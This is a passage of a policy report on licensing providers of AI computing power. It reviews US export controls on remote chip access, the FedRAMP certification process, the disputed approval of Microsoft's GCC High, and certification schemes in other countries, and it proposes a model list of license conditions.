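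The bill had not become law by November 18, 2026, according to WilmerHale. Latham & Watkins reported after the House vote that it was awaiting action in the Senate Banking Committee. Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the Senate's version, S. 3519, in December 2025. The think tank IAPS supports the legislation because it would remove doubt about BIS's authority, but its paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* finds the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow. Both versions lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on January 3, 2027.

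Congress's failure to pass the bill so far does not prove that BIS lacks the power, because Congress sometimes clarifies an authority that an agency already has, and bills stall for many reasons. But a statute would give more legal certainty both to BIS and to a provider deciding whether to invest in a foreign data center.

### The claim that some rentals were already unlawful

BIS also maintains that some of these rentals broke the law before November 2026. It relies on an older control, in force since November 17, 2023, which requires a license to ship advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in May 2026 guidance that this control covers subsidiaries elsewhere in the world.

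In the preamble to the November rule, BIS argues that shipments "for" an entity include not only shipments "to" it but also those made on a restricted company's behalf, for example when that company paid for the chips or was the data center's main remote user, with more than half of the center's total computing power. BIS says companies that violated the older control should report themselves, which usually reduces the penalty.

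This older test and the new threshold can give different answers. The following table assumes a single restricted company renting H100s from a data center outside the United States:

| Chips in the data center | Chips the company rents | Share of the total | Aggregate TPP | License under the older control, as BIS reads it | License under the new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 6.3 million | No | No |
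| 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 9.5 million | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 31.7 million | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 60% | 95.0 million | Yes | Yes |

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments contestable, and the National Law Review commentary mocks BIS for announcing in 2026 that a prohibition had existed since 2023. Companies had reasons to think there was no such prohibition. BIS had published two opinions that rentals were not exports, supported a bill to change that, and announced in 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have restricted some rentals.

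BIS's reading is plausible when an operator built a data center at a Chinese company's request and with that company's money, because the chips in it were "for" that company in the ordinary sense. It is much less plausible when an operator bought chips to serve any customer and later found that one Chinese tenant was using 51% of them. The 50% figure does not appear in the part of the older control that BIS quotes, and a supplier in 2023 could hardly have guessed it.

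### The 2024 proposal on identifying customers

The government had earlier tried to regulate rentals from American data centers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US companies that sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal came from two executive orders. The first, signed by President Trump on January 19, 2021, addressed foreign hackers who rented American servers, launched attacks from them and disappeared before investigators could trace them. The second, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, added the reporting of large training runs.

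The proposal had four main duties or powers:

- Providers would run a customer identification program for foreign customers, and make sure that foreign companies reselling their services did the same.
- They would certify to the department every year that the program was in place.
- They would report foreign customers' transactions that could lead to the training of a large AI model useful for malicious cyber activity.
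- The department could restrict or forbid accounts for particular foreign persons, or for customers in countries that hackers often use.

Unlike the November rule, the identification duty had no minimum size, since a hacker may need only one server. It would have covered thousands of customers irrelevant to AI policy. A provider could get an exemption from the duty by running an approved program to deter abuse of its services.

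The comment period closed in April 2024, and the Biden administration did not finalize the proposal before leaving office. On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked the 2023 order, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. He left his own 2021 order in place, so the Commerce Department could still finalize the identification part. The proposal has no legal force until the department issues a final rule.

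### What export law lacks as a safety license

The November rule and the 2024 proposal do not cover domestic customers. If an American start-up rented enough chips in Texas for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, neither measure would require the provider to ask what the chips were for. California's SB 53 places duties on developers of models that large, but not on the companies that rent them chips.

The laws behind the two measures could not support licensing an American provider with American customers, however the measures were redrafted. The 2018 act is about exports. The two executive orders based these duties on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings in which foreigners have an interest. The Remote Access Security Act would not provide a basis either, because its definition covers only foreign persons.

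For domestic companies, the Biden administration used a different statute, the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information about industries that matter to national defense. Under the 2023 order, anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and capacity, and developers had to report on their largest models. BIS proposed in September 2024 to collect such reports every quarter, but the order was revoked before the proposal became final. A regulator could use these reports to learn which providers exist, but the reporting requirement would not give it the power to close one down.

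An export license also differs from a license to operate. It permits a transaction, and a data center with no restricted customers never needs one under the new threshold. BIS asks who the customers are and how many chips they can use, but the November rule sets no general standard for protecting model weights, requires no outside audit and makes nobody responsible for stopping a dangerous training run. BIS could attach security conditions to individual licenses, but the rule abolished the Data Center Validated End-User program, through which BIS had offered data centers advance approval on such terms.

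Parts of the rule would still be worth copying. Besides using TPP and counting linked sites together, a domestic law could take account of a company's ultimate parent and treat a customer's refusal to give information as grounds for refusing service. These provisions already exist, and suppliers and data centers would have had some practice with them by the time lawmakers acted. Lawmakers would still need a new statute, which Congress has ample power to pass because renting out computing power across state lines is interstate commerce.

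### Bills that would have covered domestic customers

California came close to adopting such duties in 2024. SB 1047, a bill mainly about the developers of very large models, had a section on companies that operate computing clusters. That section would have applied when any customer, American or foreign, rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, generally one that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. The operator would have had to identify the customer, assess whether it intended to train such a model, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut down the customer's work promptly.

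The bill defined a cluster as machines joined by a fast network and capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that speed takes about 101,000 H100s with 16-bit numbers, or half as many with 8-bit numbers. But 32,500 chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days, so a provider could have hosted a run of the size that concerned the legislature without having a cluster as the bill defined it.

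Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it took no account of where a model would be used. Neither objection concerned the bill's duties for cluster operators, but the legislature left those duties out of SB 53 the following year. A single state may be the wrong place to impose them, because a provider can build its next cluster in another state.

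A bipartisan group of senators led by Mitt Romney introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act in December 2024. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to address the risk that frontier AI could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The bill covered both the companies supplying computing power and the developers using it, so one office could have compared their reports. It expired two weeks later, when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025.

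## Writing the conditions of a license

A licensing authority has to decide what a provider must show to get a license and what it must keep doing afterward. The nearest US precedent is the Data Center Validated End-User program, in which BIS offered foreign data centers standing approval to receive advanced chips. BIS created the program in October 2024, expanded it in January 2025 and abolished it in November 2026. Although the program applied only to data centers abroad, most of its conditions would suit a domestic license.

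### What an applicant had to show

Once BIS had approved a data center, suppliers could ship chips there without applying for a license each time. BIS already ran a similar program for companies in China and India, which covered Samsung's memory-chip factory in Xi'an. The rule creating the new program (Federal Register, 2024) opened it to data centers in countries where exporters needed a license to send advanced chips, except countries under a US arms embargo.

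An applicant had to describe its ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any dealings with armed forces or with companies on US sanctions lists. It had to list its current and potential customers unless a law prevented it. It also had to describe each site's physical security, network, and rules on which employees could enter or log in. It had to submit plans for vetting staff, handling security incidents, controlling its customers' access and keeping Chinese equipment out of the data center. One plan had to state how much computing power each intended use required, and BIS could have compared those figures with the operator's later reports.

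The operator's government had to give the United States assurances that the technology would be safe. According to BIS, a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments then decided on the application. If the committee approved it, BIS sent the operator a letter listing the permitted items and conditions tailored to the risks. One example in the rule was a limit on how much computing power the operator could provide to companies of concern. BIS applied this idea far more widely in November 2026.

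### What an approved operator had to keep doing

Every six months, the operator had to report its inventory of chips, when they had arrived, who had received them, how it was using them, and what each current customer was doing with them. It also had to report important changes promptly. BIS could inspect the records and visit the site. Each approval covered particular sites, and the operator could move chips within a country only between its own approved sites.

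The rule required operators to report their "current customers", which an operator could take to mean customers on the day it wrote the report. A developer that rented several thousand chips for 90 days, long enough for a large training run, might then never appear in a report. A license should require operators to report everyone who rented during the reporting period.

BIS could revise, suspend or revoke an approval, as it did in the older program when it removed the Chinese subsidiaries of Intel, Samsung and SK hynix from the list.

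### The conditions of January 2025

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a license to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for low-risk buyers. BIS wanted the large clusters that train frontier models to be in countries with little risk of theft or diversion.

The rule split the data center program into Universal and National status. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* explains that companies from the United States and certain partner countries could seek Universal status, a single approval to build data centers in most of the world. National status allowed a company to build in specified places up to a specified scale. Applicants for National status had to own their computing capacity, according to the US Census Bureau notice *NEW BIS LICENSE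 TYPES C76*, so a reseller that owned no chips could not have qualified.

BIS published a common set of conditions in *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* instead of writing separate ones for each operator. The operator had to report any stakes that companies from restricted countries held in it and any debts it owed them, with an exception for very small investments in some listed companies. Twice a year it had to account for its chips at each site, including any it had lost, damaged, moved or sold. It had to keep records for five years and tell BIS whenever it failed to meet a condition.

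The rooms containing the servers could not have windows, and each site needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes. The operator had to vet anyone who could enter unescorted and exclude people who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of a restricted country.

The 2025 conditions also relied heavily on FedRAMP. In 2024 BIS had asked only for a plan that complied with "relevant" standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The 2025 conditions required each data center to meet NIST's catalog of security controls at FedRAMP's High level, plus nine more of its controls, one of which involves test break-ins at the building. An independent assessor had to attest to this every year, and the assessor must have completed work on a FedRAMP High cloud service. BIS used FedRAMP's standard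 and assessors without requiring the operator to hold a FedRAMP certification. A domestic license could do the same, which would help providers that have no federal customers.

### Protecting model weights

The strictest conditions applied to the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. The operator had to store these weights on machines that no other organization used, and limit how fast data could leave those machines through any connection. If a thief could extract the weights within six months at the permitted rate, the operator could offer access only through a narrow interface, such as one that accepts questions and returns answers.

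A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 10^12 bytes. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the stricter rule would apply to any connection that could carry more than

10^12 bytes ÷ 15,800,000 seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes a second.

That is roughly 10,000 words of text a second. A popular chatbot could exceed this, but a chatbot already works through a narrow interface. The rule would have made more difference to the connections engineers use to move files.

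This condition suits a company that runs its own models. A provider that rents out raw infrastructure would struggle to meet it because it doesn't know which machines hold the weights. A license for such a provider would have to let the customer designate those machines and require the provider to limit the traffic leaving them.

### Limits on capacity by country

A US company with Universal status had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and at least three-quarters in the United States and 18 partner countries combined. It could place no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. A company with the equivalent of 1 million H100s could therefore have had up to 500,000 abroad. Up to 250,000 of those could have been outside the partner countries, including up to 70,000 in India. BIS measured these shares in aggregate TPP, so about 31,000 B200s would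 have reached the 7% limit for India.

Operators needed BIS's permission to train the most advanced closed models outside the favored countries, or to rent out infrastructure for training such models to companies based outside those countries. They could fine-tune such a model without permission if this took no more than 25% of the computing used in its original training. The Diffusion Rule set these limits to keep frontier training in certain countries, and they would be of little use in a domestic safety license.

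### Why the program ended and what replaced it

On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the Diffusion Rule's duties were due to take effect, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule, Issues Targeted Guidance* (Swanson, 2025) lists BIS's reasons as unnecessary burdens on industry, tension with countries that the rule had put in a second tier, and harm to American innovation. The complaint about burdens could apply to the security conditions, but the one about tension concerned the ranking of countries. The FedRAMP requirement was due to start on January 15, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, but it never came into use.

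BIS expected ten applications when it created the program, but it appears never to have announced the approval of a data center operator under either version. The conditions are therefore a good source of ideas but not evidence that such a scheme works. Nobody outside the government knows what compliance would have cost or how BIS would have treated an operator that failed to meet the conditions.

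The UAE's list of approved chip recipients is a narrower form of standing approval. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export* (2026) extends an American AI company's approval to its subsidiaries. Two UAE-based AI companies are also on the list, but they must become American companies by April 6, 2027 or apply to stay on it. BIS judges applications case by case on US national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's ability to comply and its record. This gives BIS much more discretion than the 2025 conditions did and leaves applicants less sure what they must do to qualify.

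### The January 2026 conditions for chips sold to China

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the usual presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips exported to China and Macau. The chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed, and the exporter must meet a list of conditions. Nvidia's H200 is eligible, but the B200 is too powerful.

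Several conditions protect American supply. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay any US customer's order. It must also show that the total processing performance (TPP) of all units of the product sent to China and Macau will not exceed half that of the units it has shipped for use in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped 1 million H200s for US use, it could export at most 500,000 to China and Macau.

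The other conditions concern the buyer and are closer to what a provider's license would need:

- The buyer must describe the KYC checks that it uses to keep out military users and other prohibited parties, and the exporter must pass the description to BIS.
- The exporter must list the intended remote users of the chips that are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or have their ultimate parent there.
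- The exporter must describe the physical security at the buyer's site.
- A buyer that rents out the chips must not give prohibited parties remote access to algorithms trained on them, and must restrict transfers of model weights.

The restriction on model weights is badly drafted. It bars transfers to any user "not previously disclosed on the license or without authorization from BIS", so it is unclear whether disclosing a user is enough or BIS must also approve the transfer. The 2025 conditions expressly allowed companies to publish their weights on purpose. The January conditions contain no such exemption, so a Chinese developer that rents H200s cannot be sure it may release an open-weight model. The restriction also makes the provider responsible for transfers that it normally cannot see.

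An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chips' specifications before each shipment, though it may test only a sample. The laboratory cannot have a financial stake in any party or earn anything from the export except its fee. If BIS withdraws a laboratory's qualification, exporters that use it lose access to case-by-case review until they find another laboratory.

This testing covers only the chips. No independent assessor has to check the buyer's security or its KYC procedures, although BIS reserves the right to verify what the exporter certifies. The 2025 conditions would have required yearly outside testing of an approved data center in Brazil, while a buyer in China needs only to describe its security. The two rules' different aims partly explain this, since American developers are unlikely to store their best models in a Chinese buyer's data center. But a safety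 license should follow the 2025 approach, because a description doesn't show that the guards or the customer checks exist.

### Licensing a company, a site or a contract

The 2024 program approved individual sites, the Universal status of 2025 covered a whole company, and the January 2026 licenses cover particular exports. A domestic scheme could set the scope of its licenses in any of these ways.

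A company license suits ownership rules and customer checks, which a provider normally handles centrally. It also spares the provider dozens of applications. But the regulator may hesitate to withdraw the license over problems at one data center if thousands of customers depend on the others.

Site licenses avoid that problem and suit physical security, which can vary a lot between buildings. But a provider can move a customer's work from one site to another in minutes, so somebody still has to look at the company as a whole. If each contract needed a license, the regulator would know exactly who was getting how much computing power. That would be unworkable for customers who rent by the hour, and is realistic only for a few very large deals, such as the one between SpaceX and Anthropic.

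The best arrangement is probably a company license with a schedule of approved sites. The regulator could remove one site without closing the others, and the provider would notify the regulator of very large contracts before they began. The Universal program similarly required companies to give BIS 60 days' notice before building in a new country.

### Fixed rules or required outcomes

A ban on windows is a fixed rule. An inspector can check it in an afternoon, and a provider knows what to build. But fixed rules go out of date, and a provider can follow all of them and still be vulnerable to theft. The 2025 conditions also specified outcomes, for example by requiring providers to "detect and defeat tampering" with hardware. A provider can meet an outcome with whatever technology works best, but assessors may disagree about whether it has succeeded.

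The rule on extracting weights set a fixed period of six months and left the operator to work out the data rate, which rises with the size of the model. Regulators should use a measure like this where they can find one. Otherwise, they could state the outcome and specify a test, for example that a hired team of hackers fails to copy a dummy file of weights within a month.

### Public or confidential terms

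The 2024 program set each operator's conditions in a private letter, while the 2025 version published one set for all operators. Private conditions can be tailored to an unusual site, and they keep details such as guard schedules from attackers. But they also make favoritism easier, since a provider with political connections could negotiate weaker conditions without its competitors finding out.

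A regulator should publish the standard conditions, the names of license holders and any exemption it grants, but keep customer lists, network plans and site security plans confidential. Publishing an exemption could occasionally reveal a weakness, in which case the regulator could delay the details until the provider had fixed it.

### A model list of conditions

The table below assumes a company license with approved sites. The license is for providers that can offer one customer at least 51 million aggregate TPP (total processing performance), enough for a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. The last column gives the closest precedent for each condition.

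| Condition | Record that would prove it | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Report major owners, large loans and any change of control | Share register, loan agreements and a statement signed by a senior officer | 2025 conditions |
| Account for every advanced chip at each site | Ledger of serial numbers, with purchase invoices and proof of sale or disposal | 2025 conditions, without serial numbers |
| Identify each large customer and its ultimate parent before giving access | Customer file with ownership documents, and the dates of the check and of first access | January 2026 rule, in part |
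| Tell the regulator before giving one customer capacity above the threshold | The notice, the contract and the record of chips assigned | None |
| Record how many chips each large customer uses, and when | Billing and usage logs, kept for five years | 2024 program |
| Meet the FedRAMP High standard | Independent assessor's yearly report, including faults not yet fixed | 2025 conditions |
| Respond to an intrusion within 15 minutes | Alarm logs and results of unannounced drills | 2025 conditions |
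| Vet everyone who can enter the server rooms unescorted | Vetting files, compared with the door logs | 2025 conditions |
| Limit traffic leaving machines that a customer designates as holding weights | Customer's written designation, network settings and traffic logs | 2025 conditions, adapted |
| Report stolen weights, missing chips or tampering within three days | Incident log showing times of discovery and reporting | 2025 conditions, with 30 days |
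| Be able to stop a customer's work within an hour of a lawful order | Results of a yearly drill, and the contract clause that permits it | California's SB 1047 |
| Admit inspectors and give them records | Log of visits and requests, including refusals | 2024 program |

The 2025 conditions gave operators 30 days to report the theft of chips in transit. That may be acceptable for hardware, but a thief can copy model weights and pass them on within hours, so the list allows only three days to report their theft. The provider should run the cut-off drill on its own test jobs, because an unplanned stop could set a customer's training back by days.

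Most of these records come from the provider, which could alter them or leave things out. The chip ledger is the easiest to check, because the manufacturer has its own record of what it sold. The traffic logs are among the hardest, since a customer may know how much data it meant to send but not what a thief took.

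## Certifying a provider before it may operate

Before licensing a provider, a regulator needs to verify that it meets the conditions. Governments already run similar checks on the cloud services they buy. The American program, FedRAMP, is the closest model for AI compute because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used its standard and its assessors in the January 2025 conditions for data centers.

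The US government created FedRAMP in 2011 so that a cloud company would not need a separate security review from every agency. It belongs to the General Services Administration, which does much of the government's buying. According to FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules*, Congress wrote the program into law at the end of 2022, and the White House budget office told FedRAMP in July 2024 to certify many more services and automate the work. FedRAMP published the resulting Consolidated Rules for 2026 in June. They already apply to new applicants on its newer route, called 20x, and will bind everyone from January 1, 2027.

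FedRAMP certifies a service, but each agency that wants to use it must then formally accept the risk by granting an "authorization to operate". FedRAMP used to call its own approvals authorizations too, but changed the word to avoid confusion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*. A licensing scheme could separate the same two decisions, with technical staff certifying the provider and the regulator deciding whether to let it operate.

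### Classes A to D

The 2026 rules replaced three levels (Low, Moderate and High) with four classes. The last column of the table shows how many services had a 20x certification on November 3, 2026, according to the count in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026).

| Class | Nearest old level | Test by an independent assessor | Automated checks for each security indicator (20x) | 20x certifications |
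|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None; an entry class | Optional, if another scheme has assessed the service recently | Optional | 7 |
| B | Low | Required | One recommended | 12, all from the pilot |
| C | Moderate | Required | At least two | 1, plus about 14 from the pilot |
| D | High | Required | At least four | None |

FedRAMP's classes show how much information a provider puts in its package, and FedRAMP says they are not security levels. A Class D service is therefore not necessarily more secure than a Class B one. FedRAMP explains that higher classes cost more because agencies expect far more detail about how the service runs than private customers normally get. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls* adds that many companies with strong security choose Class A or B to keep their government prices close to their commercial ones.

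A law that copied BIS's 2025 conditions and only changed "High" to "Class D" would require more evidence without specifying how much protection providers must have. The law should name the controls that providers must have in place.

### From application to approval

A company seeking a Class C certification through 20x must first list its service in FedRAMP's public Marketplace, say how agencies might use it, and show that it is making progress. Then it assembles a certification package. FedRAMP's certification rules (2026) require the package to contain an overview of the service, a record of how the company meets each requirement and how the company and the assessor checked this, and a sample of the reports the company will send after approval. Much of this goes into structured files that an agency's software can read.

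The company must verify the package within the seven days before it applies, and it must apply in its own name. FedRAMP used to accept applications from assessors on a company's behalf, but this left people unsure who was responsible for the contents. The company is now accountable for everything in the package, including anything a consultant wrote.

The 20x route relies on Key Security Indicators, which are outcomes such as logging every change to the system or restricting network traffic. The company must write automated checks that keep testing whether it achieves them. For example, to show that it restricts traffic, it might run one program that compares the firewall settings with an approved list every hour and another that tries a forbidden connection and confirms that it fails. Class C requires two checks and Class D requires four, presumably because checks of different kinds are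 harder to fool together than one alone.

An independent assessor that FedRAMP recognizes must have finished testing the service within the previous three months. If the test is between three and nine months old, an assessor can update it by reviewing only what has changed. The company must give the assessor evidence that its security measures exist in practice, and the assessor must check every rule. The assessor then writes a summary that includes any failures and disputes, and the company must put this summary in its package, according to FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026).

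FedRAMP's staff review the package and expect the assessor to join them and explain its findings and concerns. FedRAMP says it is "extremely rare" for its staff to test a service themselves. Their decision therefore depends on what the company has written, what its automated checks show, and what an assessor paid by the company is willing to tell them.

After certification, each agency works out how much harm a leak or failure in its own system would do, then decides whether the service is good enough for that use. The law presumes that a certified service's security assessment is adequate, so agencies should normally reuse it instead of starting again, though an agency can still reject the service or ask for more.

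Class A is a shortcut for newcomers. A company needs an assessment from the past 12 months under FedRAMP's older rules, under GovRAMP (a similar program for state and local governments), or under SOC 2 Type II, a private-sector audit of how well a company's controls worked over several months. It must also meet a short list of FedRAMP's own rules. FedRAMP intends Class A to be temporary. An agency that wants to use the service for more than a pilot will need it to reach another class, and the outside assessment does not count toward that.

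### The older route

The older route, Rev5, is named after the fifth revision of the NIST catalog of security controls. Applicants traditionally wrote a long document, the system security plan, describing how they met each control. The assessor wrote a test plan and a test report, and the file also included a report on test break-ins and a spreadsheet dividing responsibilities between the provider and the customer. The 2026 rules remove the assessor's separate plan and report and put the information in a single record, but Rev5 applicants must still work through the list of controls.

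Most Rev5 applicants also need an agency to sponsor them. The agency must finish its own authorization and send FedRAMP a signed letter before FedRAMP decides. A company without a government customer therefore can't easily get certified through this route, and the lack of certification makes it harder to win one. The 20x route doesn't require a sponsor.

According to FedRAMP, Rev5 typically requires a provider to build a separate government version of its product, with its own infrastructure and compliance team. FedRAMP still considers Rev5 the best route for companies that run their own data centers and for those seeking Class D. A large AI compute provider would usually do both. The 20x route suits software that runs in another company's data center, where a program can check most of the settings, but a program can't confirm physical safeguards such as guard patrols or windowless server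 rooms.

It is unclear how long Rev5 will stay open to such companies. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) gives June 11, 2027 as the last day for new Rev5 applications, but FedRAMP's description of the route suggests that data center operators and Class D services will still be certified under it after 2027. As of June 2026, the Class D pilot for 20x had not started. A licensing law passed in 2027 might refer to a standard that was closed to new applicants, so it would be safer to copy the controls into the license itself.

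### Time and cost

FedRAMP opened 20x to Class C applicants on August 31, 2026, and Will reports that Perplexity, an AI search company, had earned the first full certification by the start of November. That is about two months, not counting preparation. Nearly 100 other products, including some from Anthropic, had started the process, so it is too early to say whether two months is typical. Outside estimates for the older route are usually a year or more and several hundred thousand to a few million dollars.

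For an AI compute provider, the delay would probably cost more than the certification. Take a cluster of 3,250 H100s, about the smallest that would need a license under the model conditions. If customers would pay $2 per chip-hour, the provider loses

3,250 × $2 × 8,760 hours ≈ $57 million

for each year the cluster stands idle, or about $4.7 million a month. Providers will therefore push hard for quick decisions, or for permission to start before the regulator has finished.

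### Microsoft's GCC High

FedRAMP's best-documented failure, its approval of Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), began with that kind of permission. GCC High is a version of Microsoft's email, document and meeting services for agencies and defense contractors with sensitive data. In March 2026 ProPublica published an investigation of the approval, based on internal memos, emails, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

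The Justice Department adopted the product in early 2020, after private assessors and the department itself had examined it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Biden officials who backed Microsoft software breached by China* (2026). The same year, FedRAMP began asking for detailed diagrams showing how Microsoft encrypted information as it moved between servers. For most of five years, Microsoft sent what FedRAMP considered partial answers, at irregular intervals. FedRAMP never rejected the application, and agencies could use the product in the meantime.

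Spider's Web's *Cytujemy* (2026), a Polish account of the investigation, gives some reasons for the delay. GCC High was built on Office code that different teams had written over decades, and Microsoft said complete diagrams would be too complicated to produce. Amazon and Google supplied similar material fairly easily. FedRAMP's reviewers did 18 in-depth technical analyses and spent hundreds of hours trying to understand the system. Two assessment firms working for Microsoft, Coalfire and Kratos, privately told FedRAMP that the company was not giving them full access.

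Microsoft gave customers a more reassuring account in April 2024, when Wakeman (2024) wrote on its blog, in *Support for FedRAMP in Microsoft 365 Government (GCC High)*, that Kratos had successfully assessed the product and that Microsoft was working with FedRAMP on any "outstanding administrative concerns". He listed the FBI and the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security and the Treasury among the product's users. Microsoft was also advertising GCC High as "equivalent" to a FedRAMP High service, which helped it sell to defense contractors because Pentagon rules accept equivalence in place of FedRAMP's approval.

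By then the first review had collapsed. In 2023 FedRAMP learned from the White House that Chinese state hackers had broken into senior officials' Microsoft email accounts, and FedRAMP told Microsoft to restart the process if it wanted approval. At a meeting that December, Melinda Rogers, the Justice Department's chief information officer, criticized the reviewers' work and pressed them to "get this thing over the line", former federal employees told ProPublica. Rogers later took a job at Microsoft. Microsoft told the Washington Examiner there was "absolutely no connection" between her hiring and the approval.

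FedRAMP began a new review in 2024. Its staff reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still approved the product at the end of the year, but warned agencies considering it. According to the document summarizing the decision, refusing approval "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H".

Microsoft disputes much of this. It told ProPublica that it had provided "comprehensive documentation" and fixed problems where possible, and complained that FedRAMP's requests had been vague. In *Built on Trust*, a reply on Microsoft's blog, Lorimer (2026) called the reporting flawed. He wrote that approval had followed an exhaustive review by agencies, assessors and FedRAMP, that repeated exchanges are normal for a service of this size, and that FedRAMP routinely approves services with some items still to fix under a tracked plan. GSA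 did not answer ProPublica's written questions about GCC High, but said that FedRAMP had made significant reforms since 2020 and that its role was to judge whether a company had supplied enough information.

The approval is hard to defend under GSA's own description of that role, because the reviewers had concluded that they did not have enough information. Microsoft's reply doesn't really address this. Lorimer says the company sent a great deal of material, but the diagrams FedRAMP wanted could still have been missing. ProPublica's evidence shows that FedRAMP could not tell whether GCC High was secure and approved it because refusal had become too disruptive. It does not show that GCC High was insecure.

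### Keeping the power to refuse

This could happen again under the 2026 rules. When a Rev5 applicant has a sponsor, the sponsoring agency must still authorize the product before FedRAMP decides, so the product may already be in use by then. Services with only a pilot 20x certification have also spread widely across the government, according to a FedRAMP post that Will quotes.

An AI compute license would face this problem from its first day. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and CoreWeave already run large clusters, and no regulator would shut them down over missing diagrams. If the law let them keep operating while they applied and set no deadline, they could do as Microsoft did.

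The law could let existing clusters run on a temporary permit and forbid the provider to open new ones until it has a full license. This would not cut off anybody's current service, but it would quickly hurt the provider in a market where CoreWeave doubled its active power in nine months. The law should also set a deadline for each required document and treat a missing document as grounds for refusal. The regulator needs a deadline too, since a provider with a complete application should not lose millions of dollars a month because officials are slow.

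An assessor can check walls and locks in an empty building, but needs a working system to test whether the access controls and alarms work. A SOC 2 Type II audit also requires months of operating history, which a new provider doesn't have. If the law forbade all operation before approval, new providers could not produce the evidence they need to be approved. They should therefore be allowed to run their own test jobs, and perhaps to serve customers below the licensing threshold, during the assessment.

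### Schemes in other countries

Other governments have made different choices about who does the testing and whether a provider's nationality matters. ISO 27001, listed in the table, is an international standard for managing information security.

| Scheme | Who tests | Against what | Whether ownership or location counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| India: empanelment by the electronics ministry | STQC, the ministry's own testing body | The ministry's requirements, including ISO 27001 and related standards | Government data must stay in India; foreign-owned companies can qualify |
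| Japan: ISMAP | Audit firms on a government register | A government list of controls, mostly from ISO standards | No bar on either, but the provider must disclose whether foreign laws could give access to the data |
| France: SecNumCloud | Private evaluators approved by ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency | ANSSI's own requirements, which build on ISO 27001 | Both: data must stay in the EU, and there are limits on non-EU shareholders |
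| Germany: C5 | Public accountants | A catalog of criteria from BSI, the federal cybersecurity office | No bar on either, but the provider must disclose its locations and the laws that apply |
| Australia: Hosting Certification Framework | The government, from documents the provider submits | Rules on ownership, control and suppliers | Ownership and control are the main subject |

India is the only one of the five where a government body does the technical audit, which avoids relying on private firms picked by the provider. In Japan, the auditor reports its findings on each control without giving an overall verdict, and a government committee decides whether to register the service. Germany has no approval step, and each customer judges the service for itself from an accountant's report. That would not work as a license, but certification can still become compulsory outside government. Since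 2024, German law has generally required a C5 report for cloud services that handle patients' health data.

France has the strictest ownership rule. A shareholder based outside the EU may hold no more than 24% of the provider, and all such shareholders together no more than 39%. Amazon's wholly owned French subsidiary could not qualify, however good its security was. But S3NS, which the French company Thales controls, qualified in December 2025 with a service built on Google's technology. The rule is meant to stop a foreign government from obtaining data through a parent company. A US license might need a similar rule for Chinese investors, though most applicants would be American.

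In 2016, Chinese investors bought almost half of the parent company of a Sydney data center where Australia's Defence Department kept files, and the department decided to move them out. Providers certified under Australia's scheme must now accept controls on changes in their ownership. Such controls are relevant to the neoclouds, which borrow heavily and could easily change hands.

The European Union has been trying since 2020 to agree on a single certification scheme for all its members but had not adopted one by September 2026, according to *Microsoft Fabric reaches the US government cloud, with general availability from October* (Stan, 2026). Members have disagreed about whether it should include ownership rules like France's. Governments that want to recognize each other's AI compute licenses might do better to agree on the security tests and leave ownership rules to each country.

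### What would work for AI compute

Much of FedRAMP's procedure could go into a license with little change. Its limits on the age of evidence would stop a provider from relying on tests of equipment it had since replaced. Making the provider responsible for the whole package would stop it from blaming a consultant. It would also help to have the assessor explain its findings to the reviewers. The regulator should hold part of that conversation without the provider, because Coalfire and Kratos reportedly raised their concerns about GCC High only in private.

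A licensing authority could also do more of its own testing than FedRAMP, which has to depend on outside assessors because it hopes to certify thousands of services. Far fewer companies can offer one customer enough chips for a frontier training run. A regulator with several dozen license holders could send its own inspectors to every new large site.

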